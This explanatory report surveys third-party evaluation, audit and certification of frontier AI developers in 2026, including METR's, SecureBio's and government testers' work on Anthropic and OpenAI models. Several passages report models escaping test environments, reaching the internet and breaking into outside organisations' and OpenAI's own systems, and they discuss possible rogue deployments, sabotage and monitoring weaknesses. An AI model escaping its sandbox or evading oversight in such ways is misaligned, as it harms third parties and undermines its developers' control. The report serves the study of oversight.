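# Adoption of third-party assurance and verification by AI developers

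## What third-party assurance is and who takes part

Third-party assurance of artificial intelligence (AI) is a check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by an independent organisation whose findings other people can rely on. Those people are mostly customers, insurers, investors and regulators. Outside checks are routine for company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI gets much less outside checking than its importance warrants. Several of the paper's many co-authors have a stake in the matter because they work for organisations that assess AI systems, but the paper describes the work involved in unusual detail.

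The case for outside checks starts with the fact that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer knows how it trained a model, the conditions of its safety tests, and whether it left bad results out of what it published. Outsiders see only the product and what the developer chooses to publish. Publishing more helps only partly, because some details are trade secrets, others would help attackers get around the safeguards, and many mean little to non-specialists.

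The developer also has reasons to judge its own work leniently. It wants to ship its model quickly, yet it also decides whether the model is too dangerous to ship. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Even without bad faith, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. And if buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one gets no credit for its extra effort.

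*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests the company produced or assessors it picked. This slightly overstates the case, because government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, and their tests have found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

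### First, second and third parties

The testing and certification trade distinguishes three kinds of check, using vocabulary set out in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). In a first-party check, the product's provider or someone under the provider's control examines the product. An outside consultant who carries out a developer's internal audit is therefore still doing first-party work. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

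Regulators are hard to classify in this scheme. ISO/IEC classes regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as second parties because they act on users' behalf, but writers on AI generally count government testers as third parties, along with nonprofit and commercial testers. This looser usage does little harm, though a government that tests models may also be a large customer for them.

### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, accreditation

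An evaluation measures or describes some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. It is usually a test of what a model can do or tends to do. On 5 May 2026, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can see what the models can do without them.

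Verification is narrower because the assessor checks only whether a particular claim is true. A developer might state how much computing power it used to train a model, and the assessor would check the figure against the logs. ISO/IEC reserves the word "verification" for claims about things that have already happened. If a developer claims that a model will work safely in a hospital next year, an assessor can at most "validate" the claim, which means confirming that it is plausible.

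In an audit, the assessor systematically gathers evidence, which may be confidential, and compares it with criteria set beforehand. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, judges in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that lawmakers defined the requirement too narrowly to change employers' behavior much.

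Certification is an assessor's statement, at the end of an assessment, that a product or organisation meets a named standard. One AI example is AIUC-1, a certification from AIUC (the AI Underwriting Company) for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. When a developer makes such a statement about itself, it is called a "declaration". A certificate provides assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

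Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition, after examination, that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) supports accreditation as a way to tell good assessors from bad. He is chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so he has a commercial interest in accreditation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for audits of the most capable models, when none yet existed.

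Few people keep to these definitions. CDT uses "third-party AI assessment" as a blanket term for work that others call assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "audit" alone what the assessor examined or what standard they compared it with, if any. A model described as having passed "an audit" may have been tested by a small team that put questions to it for three weeks.

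### From a finding to a decision

An assurance arrangement has up to four parties. The developer builds the system, and the assessor examines it. The relying party acts on the assessor's findings, for example when an insurer sets a premium, a hospital signs a contract or a regulator opens an inquiry. The fourth party, where there is one, accredits or licenses the assessor. Several US bills would have government license private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to verify AI systems. Other organisations mainly promote assurance rather than carry it out. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that aims to make audits of leading AI companies possible, with a few pilot audits of its own.

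Suppose an assessor tests an unreleased model and finds a serious cybersecurity weakness. It records the evidence and test conditions and shows a draft report to the developer, who may correct factual errors and ask to redact sensitive details. The developer may also dispute the finding or press for a narrower scope that would exclude it. Desai thinks an assessor's independence matters most at this point. If the finding stands, the developer decides whether to test further, fix the weakness, restrict the release or go ahead regardless. Its board ought to see the full report. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026, undertaking to have internal controls, audits and board oversight.

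The relying party, such as a customer, usually gets a summary of the assessment. To use it, the customer needs to know who did the assessment, what expertise they had, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Readers can easily mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement. The accrediting body does not need to see the model, because its role is to check whether the assessor did the job properly.

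The public record often doesn't show what a developer did about an evaluator's findings. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response. They counted a response only if the company had documented it and credited it to the finding, so the 154 would include any problem a company fixed without saying so. The figure therefore probably overstates how often developers do nothing. Firm government action was even rarer in the public record. Of a somewhat wider set of 211 findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

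### One-off, renewable and continuous checks

Much outside testing of leading models has been one-off. The assessor gets access to a particular version, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send queries to the model, and reports before the release or soon after. Some one-off work goes deeper. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

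The conclusions of a one-off report can become misleading within days or weeks because developers constantly adjust their models, filters and the surrounding software.

An assessor who issues a renewable certificate deals with this by checking the product again at intervals, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance. The assessor may suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the standard. AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' body, now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an established examination of a supplier's controls over matters such as security. The offering includes quarterly technical retests of the AI agents. A customer can easily tell whether a certificate is current, but learns little about what happened between tests.

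In the continuous form, the assessor may run automated monitoring alongside the product, which logs changes and raises an alert when the system departs from its certified settings. It may instead place people inside the company with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend such embedded assessors for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also note that embedded assessors take up staff time on both sides and may learn secrets unrelated to their task. Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement of this kind.

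A company might well need all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the frequency of each check on how fast the thing being checked changes: an in-depth review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a special review when the developer trains or releases a major model or has an incident, and constant automated monitoring of the product's settings and behaviour.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

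In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much an assessor can see, which is separate from how often the assessor looks. A level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An assessor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the assessor examines | What the assessor takes on trust | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
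|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months: several model versions through an API, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, for months: samples of training and testing logs, incident and decision records, staff across departments; the assessor reruns some of the company's own tests | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
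| AAL-3, high | Any part of the company, over several years: full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously: several independent teams, tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion and that well-studied cryptography holds | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

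Extending an assessment from a single system to the whole company addresses the risk that an audit is accurate about what it covered but misleading about the company. The assessor may have examined the flagship chatbot while the company was using a riskier model internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may enable harm once a developer connects it to other tools. The company may also protect its public product well but its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the assessor found effective.

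At AAL-1, an assessor can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the assessor can also catch carelessness and the selective reporting of good results. The assessor doesn't have much chance against a company that sets out to hide something until AAL-3, and AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will. The intended uses include an agreement between the United States and China in which neither side would take the other's word.

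Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading group, such as companies that in the past year built a system within three months of the state of the art. This timetable looks optimistic in hindsight. The visits to Anthropic and OpenAI gave assessors a closer view of internal systems than an ordinary API test does, but AAL-2 calls for months, and the Anthropic visit lasted three weeks and the OpenAI visit six days. At OpenAI, the assessors could not query the model involved in the incident.

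### Frontier developers and application developers

The scale covers frontier developers. It excludes application developers, the far more numerous companies that build products on models usually made by others. The rationale is that the maker of a model controls its basic behaviour, and an improvement there benefits every product built on it. A company that substantially extends a frontier model, say by training it further or giving it major new tools, counts as a frontier developer. The scale applies only partly to models whose weights anyone may download.

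Frontier developers find it hard to decide how much to reveal to an assessor, who needs access to the information that competitors and spies would most want. There is no standard contract, and terms are mostly negotiated case by case and seldom made public. The assessor may also find something about the company's internal use of AI that no customer had asked about.

An application developer has fewer such secrets and less to show. It can show an assessor its own instructions to the model, its data, its filters and the permissions it gives an agent, but it cannot give access to a model that belongs to its supplier. An audit of its product is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model, and if the supplier changes that model, earlier test results may no longer hold. An application developer is also more likely to want a recognised certificate that it can show to many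 customers than a months-long inquiry. Price matters more to it too, and Desai, who sells the process, makes the fair point that one too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market.

### What "adoption" can mean

A developer may have tried outside assurance once, as Anthropic did in a three-week trial with METR. The trial showed that giving METR access was workable and useful, but it did not commit Anthropic to anything for its next model.

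Routine purchase means that a developer brings in an assessor for every major release, or every quarter or year, whether by habit, under contract or because it is required to. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor annually. An application developer that keeps its certificate current has also adopted assurance as a routine.

In the most demanding sense of third-party assurance, a serious finding stops a product's release until the developer has dealt with it. Frontier developers' published safety frameworks commit them to much less. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as providing for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible", which lets the developer decide whether to seek an evaluation at all. A company can commission an assessment before every launch and publish the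 full report without letting the findings delay a release.

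## How far the leading AI companies use outside assessors today

Through 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside assessors for successive flagship models. Where the dates are public, each test took two to three weeks. Google and Meta have let an assessor study their internal models. Less is documented about xAI and the leading Chinese developers. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The rest comes from assessors' reports, in which they usually explain the limits of their access.

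### Tests before a release

Anthropic's regular outside tester is METR, which tested three successive versions of Claude Mythos in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and Fable share the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. METR's findings about the model's abilities therefore apply to both products, but they do not show how well Fable's extra safeguards work.

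In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried before could solve. METR wrote that it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The scores fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic had shared a little more evidence consistent with this.

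By September, METR was doing less testing and more reviewing. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR supplemented this with a few tasks of its own, including an open-ended research project and a cut-down version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. It had ten business days of API access, with the model's written reasoning visible. The likely reason for the shift is that models have become too capable for the tests METR can build. As a result, METR's conclusions depended more on whether the developer's figures were right.

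METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These observations date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model, which Anthropic released in finished form on 9 November. Between those dates, METR learned far more about Anthropic from a separate project inside the company, and it advises readers to consult that project instead. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it for the system card.

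Anthropic uses these results mostly to support its own conclusions. In the Fable 5.1 card, it rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that the results of METR's tests were consistent with this. The Fable 5.2 card also has a section on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

OpenAI spreads the work over more specialists. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks on AI systems, tested how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The card also has sections on UK AISI and Apollo Research, which both tested whether the model behaves as its makers intend. UK AISI also examined monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, for instance from the model's written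 reasoning. Both organisations also appeared in OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights an exploratory test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 could carry out alone.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio could test the model with its full safeguards, with the separate biology filters switched off, and in an unreleased "railfree" form with neither the filters nor the model's own trained refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full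 ability, but SecureBio kept control of the method.

The model scored about 61% on a test of virology knowledge, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6% and about three points above GPT-6 Astra. It scored lower than its predecessor on two other tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step up in biological ability. The important finding was that the first GPT-6.2 version, with the filters off, refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's test requests for help in getting past the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request under the same conditions.

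After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would probably not have got help even without the fix. The weakness was in a backup safeguard, which matters when somebody tricks the filters or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. Still, an outside finding clearly changed the model before release, and OpenAI made the change in about a week. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, fifteen days after customers began using the model.

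SecureBio had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the railfree version did better on the screening task than any model SecureBio had tested before. OpenAI had used outside testers even earlier. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. Another developer replied that it used outside organisations but preferred not to name them, an answer of very little use to customers.

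### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google named several testers when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, including UK AISI, Apollo Research and two security firms, Vaultis and Dreadnode. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a deeper assessment from the spring of 2026, its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models in-house. METR studied what the models could do, how they behaved and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

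In this exercise, unlike in a pre-release test, METR asked four competitors the same questions, which makes comparison possible, and looked at models in internal use, where a company can take risks that no customer sees. The exercise is also the strongest recent evidence that Meta has had any outside assessment. METR lists Meta, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as partners in earlier risk assessment pilots.

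xAI signed the agreement of May 2026 under which the US government's CAISI tests models before release. An agreement with one government agency gives customers and insurers little to read, though it may well give the agency a good deal.

Several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, so anyone can test those models without asking the developer. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. Such a test may be sound, but it isn't evidence that the developer wants outside checks, and the tester doesn't learn how the company trained the model or what it found in its own tests.

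The same caution applies to any count of outside evaluations. Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports, more than ten a month, so outside evaluation is not rare, but the count does not show how much access each assessor had. Some outside scrutiny needs no access. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability without testing the models.

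### Reviews of a developer's own safety case

A few engagements have come close to an audit. The first prominent one concerned sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines its developer's work or safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was very low, though not negligible, and asked METR to review it. METR endorsed the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. It thought the exercise came much closer than usual to the rigorous, open scrutiny it hoped for, but warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. METR was also checking a case that Anthropic had framed, and it said that outsiders should make broader assessments based on their own view of what could go wrong.

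Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of the sabotage report and other materials, so it could compare what Anthropic knew with what it published. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. It published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March and explained how the reviews differed, so readers can see what changed between the drafts, which is seldom possible with a system card.

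OpenAI's nearest equivalent was an outside review before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Once weights are public, others can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. OpenAI therefore did the retraining itself to see how dangerous the model could become in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" danger threshold. METR, SecureBio and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed the method. They read a draft paper and non-public details of the training data and test set-up, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI's model card, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data and updated an old virology test.

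In this case, the reviewers improved the experiment before an irreversible decision, when advice is most useful. However, they worked from documents and a conversation, so they could judge whether OpenAI had designed a good test but had to rely on its account of the results.

METR's most critical review appeared in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and to Anthropic's counting one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate research completely.

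METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The reassurance therefore came partly from the model having been in use for some time without incident, which can't help anyone decide whether to release the next model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed in the review, and told readers to prefer its review of the original.

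Anthropic's report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In the updated review, METR notes that Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with it in other collaborations. METR also says it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The deepest engagement so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of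 its models, mostly for analysing data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8), but it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the headline figure to a general audience the same day.

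The public cannot check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable worry. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. It had also secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it could include a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

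Access on this scale let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company's own analysis, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference.

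In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In mid-October, before this work ended, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. It kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. She is right about repeatable tests, because outsiders cannot repeat an analysis if Anthropic has removed its main inputs.

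The table sets these engagements side by side.

| Developer and subject | Assessor | What it examined | Access and time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | METR | Ability to automate AI research | API, ten business days for 5.1; questionnaire and interview for 5.1 and 5.2 | Published summaries; Anthropic cited the tests of 5.1 in support of its low risk rating |
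| Anthropic: February 2026 risk report | METR | Whether the evidence supported the conclusion | The report and non-public materials | Critical review in May; METR expected Anthropic to revise the report |
| Anthropic: pace of research and August 2026 risk report | METR | Internal data and the private report | Eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews | Two reports on 5 November, one without most of the key evidence |
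| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | Alignment, monitorability, hidden instructions | Before release | Sections in OpenAI's system card |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Biological abilities and safeguards | 18 days, including versions without safeguards | OpenAI strengthened refusals; SecureBio published after release |
| Google and Meta: internal models | METR | Abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Most capable internal models and data on their use | Frontier Risk Report in May, also covering Anthropic and OpenAI |

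### What has changed since January

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products, and that developers who gave assessors more access had great influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper put the best current practice at AAL-1.

Access has changed most, at least at Anthropic. METR's eleven weeks of interviews and internal data gave it far more access than an API test would. The length of the review and its use of interviews meet part of the description of AAL-2. But METR examined only the speed of research, not how Anthropic protects its model weights or prevents misuse, both of which a company-wide audit would cover.

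Outside assessments are still narrow in scope at all the leading companies. Each assessor covers its own subject, such as biology for SecureBio or automated research for METR, so a reader who wants a view of the whole company has to combine separate documents with different dates. Rigour is also a concern, since METR reported that its hardest tasks could not show where Mythos 5's abilities ended.

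Reporting has become more candid. METR now opens its summaries with a note on payment and editing rights, and its longer reports with a note on redactions. SecureBio checks its own work against AEF-1, an emerging common standard for transparent independent assessments. These disclosures show how assessors depend on developers but don't end that dependence. Anthropic can still edit the summary of a test or redact the evidence, and readers of the METR summaries cannot see what the editing changed.

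Monitoring has advanced furthest in form, with an assessor's staff now working inside a developer, but so far only one assessor and one company have done this.

### Which companies have adopted outside assurance

On the weakest meaning of adoption, having tried it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all qualify. xAI has at least agreed to government tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI also meet the second, because they now use outside assessors habitually. METR published at least nine pieces of work on Anthropic in 2026, counting the Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio has tested at least three successive OpenAI flagship models. METR does some of its work unpaid. The arrangement is fragile because much of the most in-depth work depends on one nonprofit and on the developers' continued goodwill. Google may also meet the second, having used several assessors over more than one release, but the evidence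 that it does so routinely is weaker. Meta seems mainly to have taken part in projects that METR organised.

No company clearly meets the third, in which the developer delays a release until it has dealt with any serious finding. OpenAI came closest when it repaired GPT-6.2 in time for release, but nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that it had committed to wait. In Anthropic's case, METR published its doubts about the early warning threshold on 5 November, four days before Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out. Anthropic decided that the new model did not trigger Autonomy Threat Model 2, the relevant level of its safety framework. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's other main risk judgements but objected to that one, citing METR's estimate.

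## What outside assessors add to in-house testing, and what could replace them

Every developer that brings in an outside assessor also tests its own models, usually at much greater length. METR's review of Mythos 5.1, for example, relied mainly on Anthropic's own results. Demand for outside assurance therefore depends on what it adds to in-house testing. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip assessors who only repeat tests it has already run well. If assessors could do the whole job, the developer could cut its own safety teams. Government laboratories, rival developers, an industry body or AI systems might also do some of what private assessors do now.

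### What a developer's own staff can do

In-house teams can start investigating an incident at once, whereas an outside team would probably still be negotiating access a day later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began checking its records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. It halted all cybersecurity testing the same day. By the next day, it had found three break-ins at outside organisations among 141,006 test runs.

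Developers can also investigate their models in more depth than most outsiders can. For a follow-up published on 9 September, Anthropic re-ran its models from chosen points in the test records and altered the evidence they saw, to check whether they would behave differently. It also examined the models' internal activity and searched its training data for a cause, going back to the Claude 4 series. To repeat this work, an outsider would need the models, the complete records and the training data. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to records and staff for a separate investigation, but few assessors get as much.

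Each outsider with access is also another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at METR that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but a developer could still reasonably worry about its trade secrets. In-house testing does not guarantee security either. In July, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure during an internal test, according to OpenAI's later technical report.

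A team can know a system very well and still not think of the right test. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real. It has since added one.

### Complement, substitute or neither

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the industry's answer in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them, because internal teams know their systems deeply. It considers outsiders most useful when a model is near a dangerous threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the testing requires classified or very specialised knowledge. This position suits the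 Forum's members because it lets them decide when outside help is appropriate, but it is mostly right, as the Forum's own list of what assessors do shows.

Some assessors confirm the developer's results by re-running its tests or by reviewing its methods and reasoning. Both require the developer to have tested the model first, so they complement in-house testing. The Forum reports that re-running a test often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in the original set-up, results that vary widely with small changes in wording, and biased scoring. The assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, and the work takes a lot of time and computing power. Reviewing methods takes much less of both, but it can't catch mistakes in how a well-designed test was run.

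Some outside assessors test the same safety claim as the developer but use their own methods. This works best alongside in-house testing, because matching results from two different methods are better evidence than a result from one.

Outside work replaces in-house work when the assessor supplies skills or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum calls this "supplementation" and concedes that its purpose is less to check safety claims than to design a specialised test or add capacity at busy times. An assessor in this role is closer to a contractor than a checker. This distinction mattered in the summer of 2026, when several developers had trouble with tests that one such firm had built.

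Outside testing neither complements nor replaces in-house testing if nobody acts on the results. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thinks outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools, including measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the checks find. Casper and colleagues found a low rate of documented responses, which is consistent with Bogen's view.

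### Internal audit

A developer can also get a second opinion on its safety work from inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how frontier developers could adopt internal audit, which is standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors check whether the company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. They differ from an in-house safety team, which designs the tests and safeguards.

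Internal auditors could examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date fast. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and incident response, stay valid for longer and require only ordinary IT and security skills. Audits of governance, which cover questions such as who can override a decision to stop a release, stay valid longest and cost least. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that developers' current external assurance covers company-wide governance.

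The paper describes advantages of a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company directs outside specialists. The company's own employees can handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists bring expertise and some independence. It also recommends auditing different subjects at different intervals. Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of model behaviour would be out of date for most of the year, but an annual audit of the board's safety committee might be enough.

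For a board, a good internal audit could do much of what an outside audit does, and with better access. Customers and insurers gain much less, because the report goes to the board and even an outsourced internal audit is still a first-party check. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to make the board or a similar body responsible for this kind of assurance, but they can choose who provides it. Internal auditors may also struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies still led by their founders, according to an earlier warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett, cited by Gomez and colleagues.

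### Faults that outsiders caught

Government testers have found faults in leading products that the developers' own teams had missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US testing body, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led OpenAI to change its software, filters and enforcement of usage rules. Anthropic reported at the time that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after the two bodies found a weakness that a simple patch would not have removed.

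These accounts come from the developers, who chose which cases to publish, and in-house teams might have found the same faults later. Even so, the outside assessors found them first, and the developers made real repairs. SecureBio's discovery of weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 is a more recent example.

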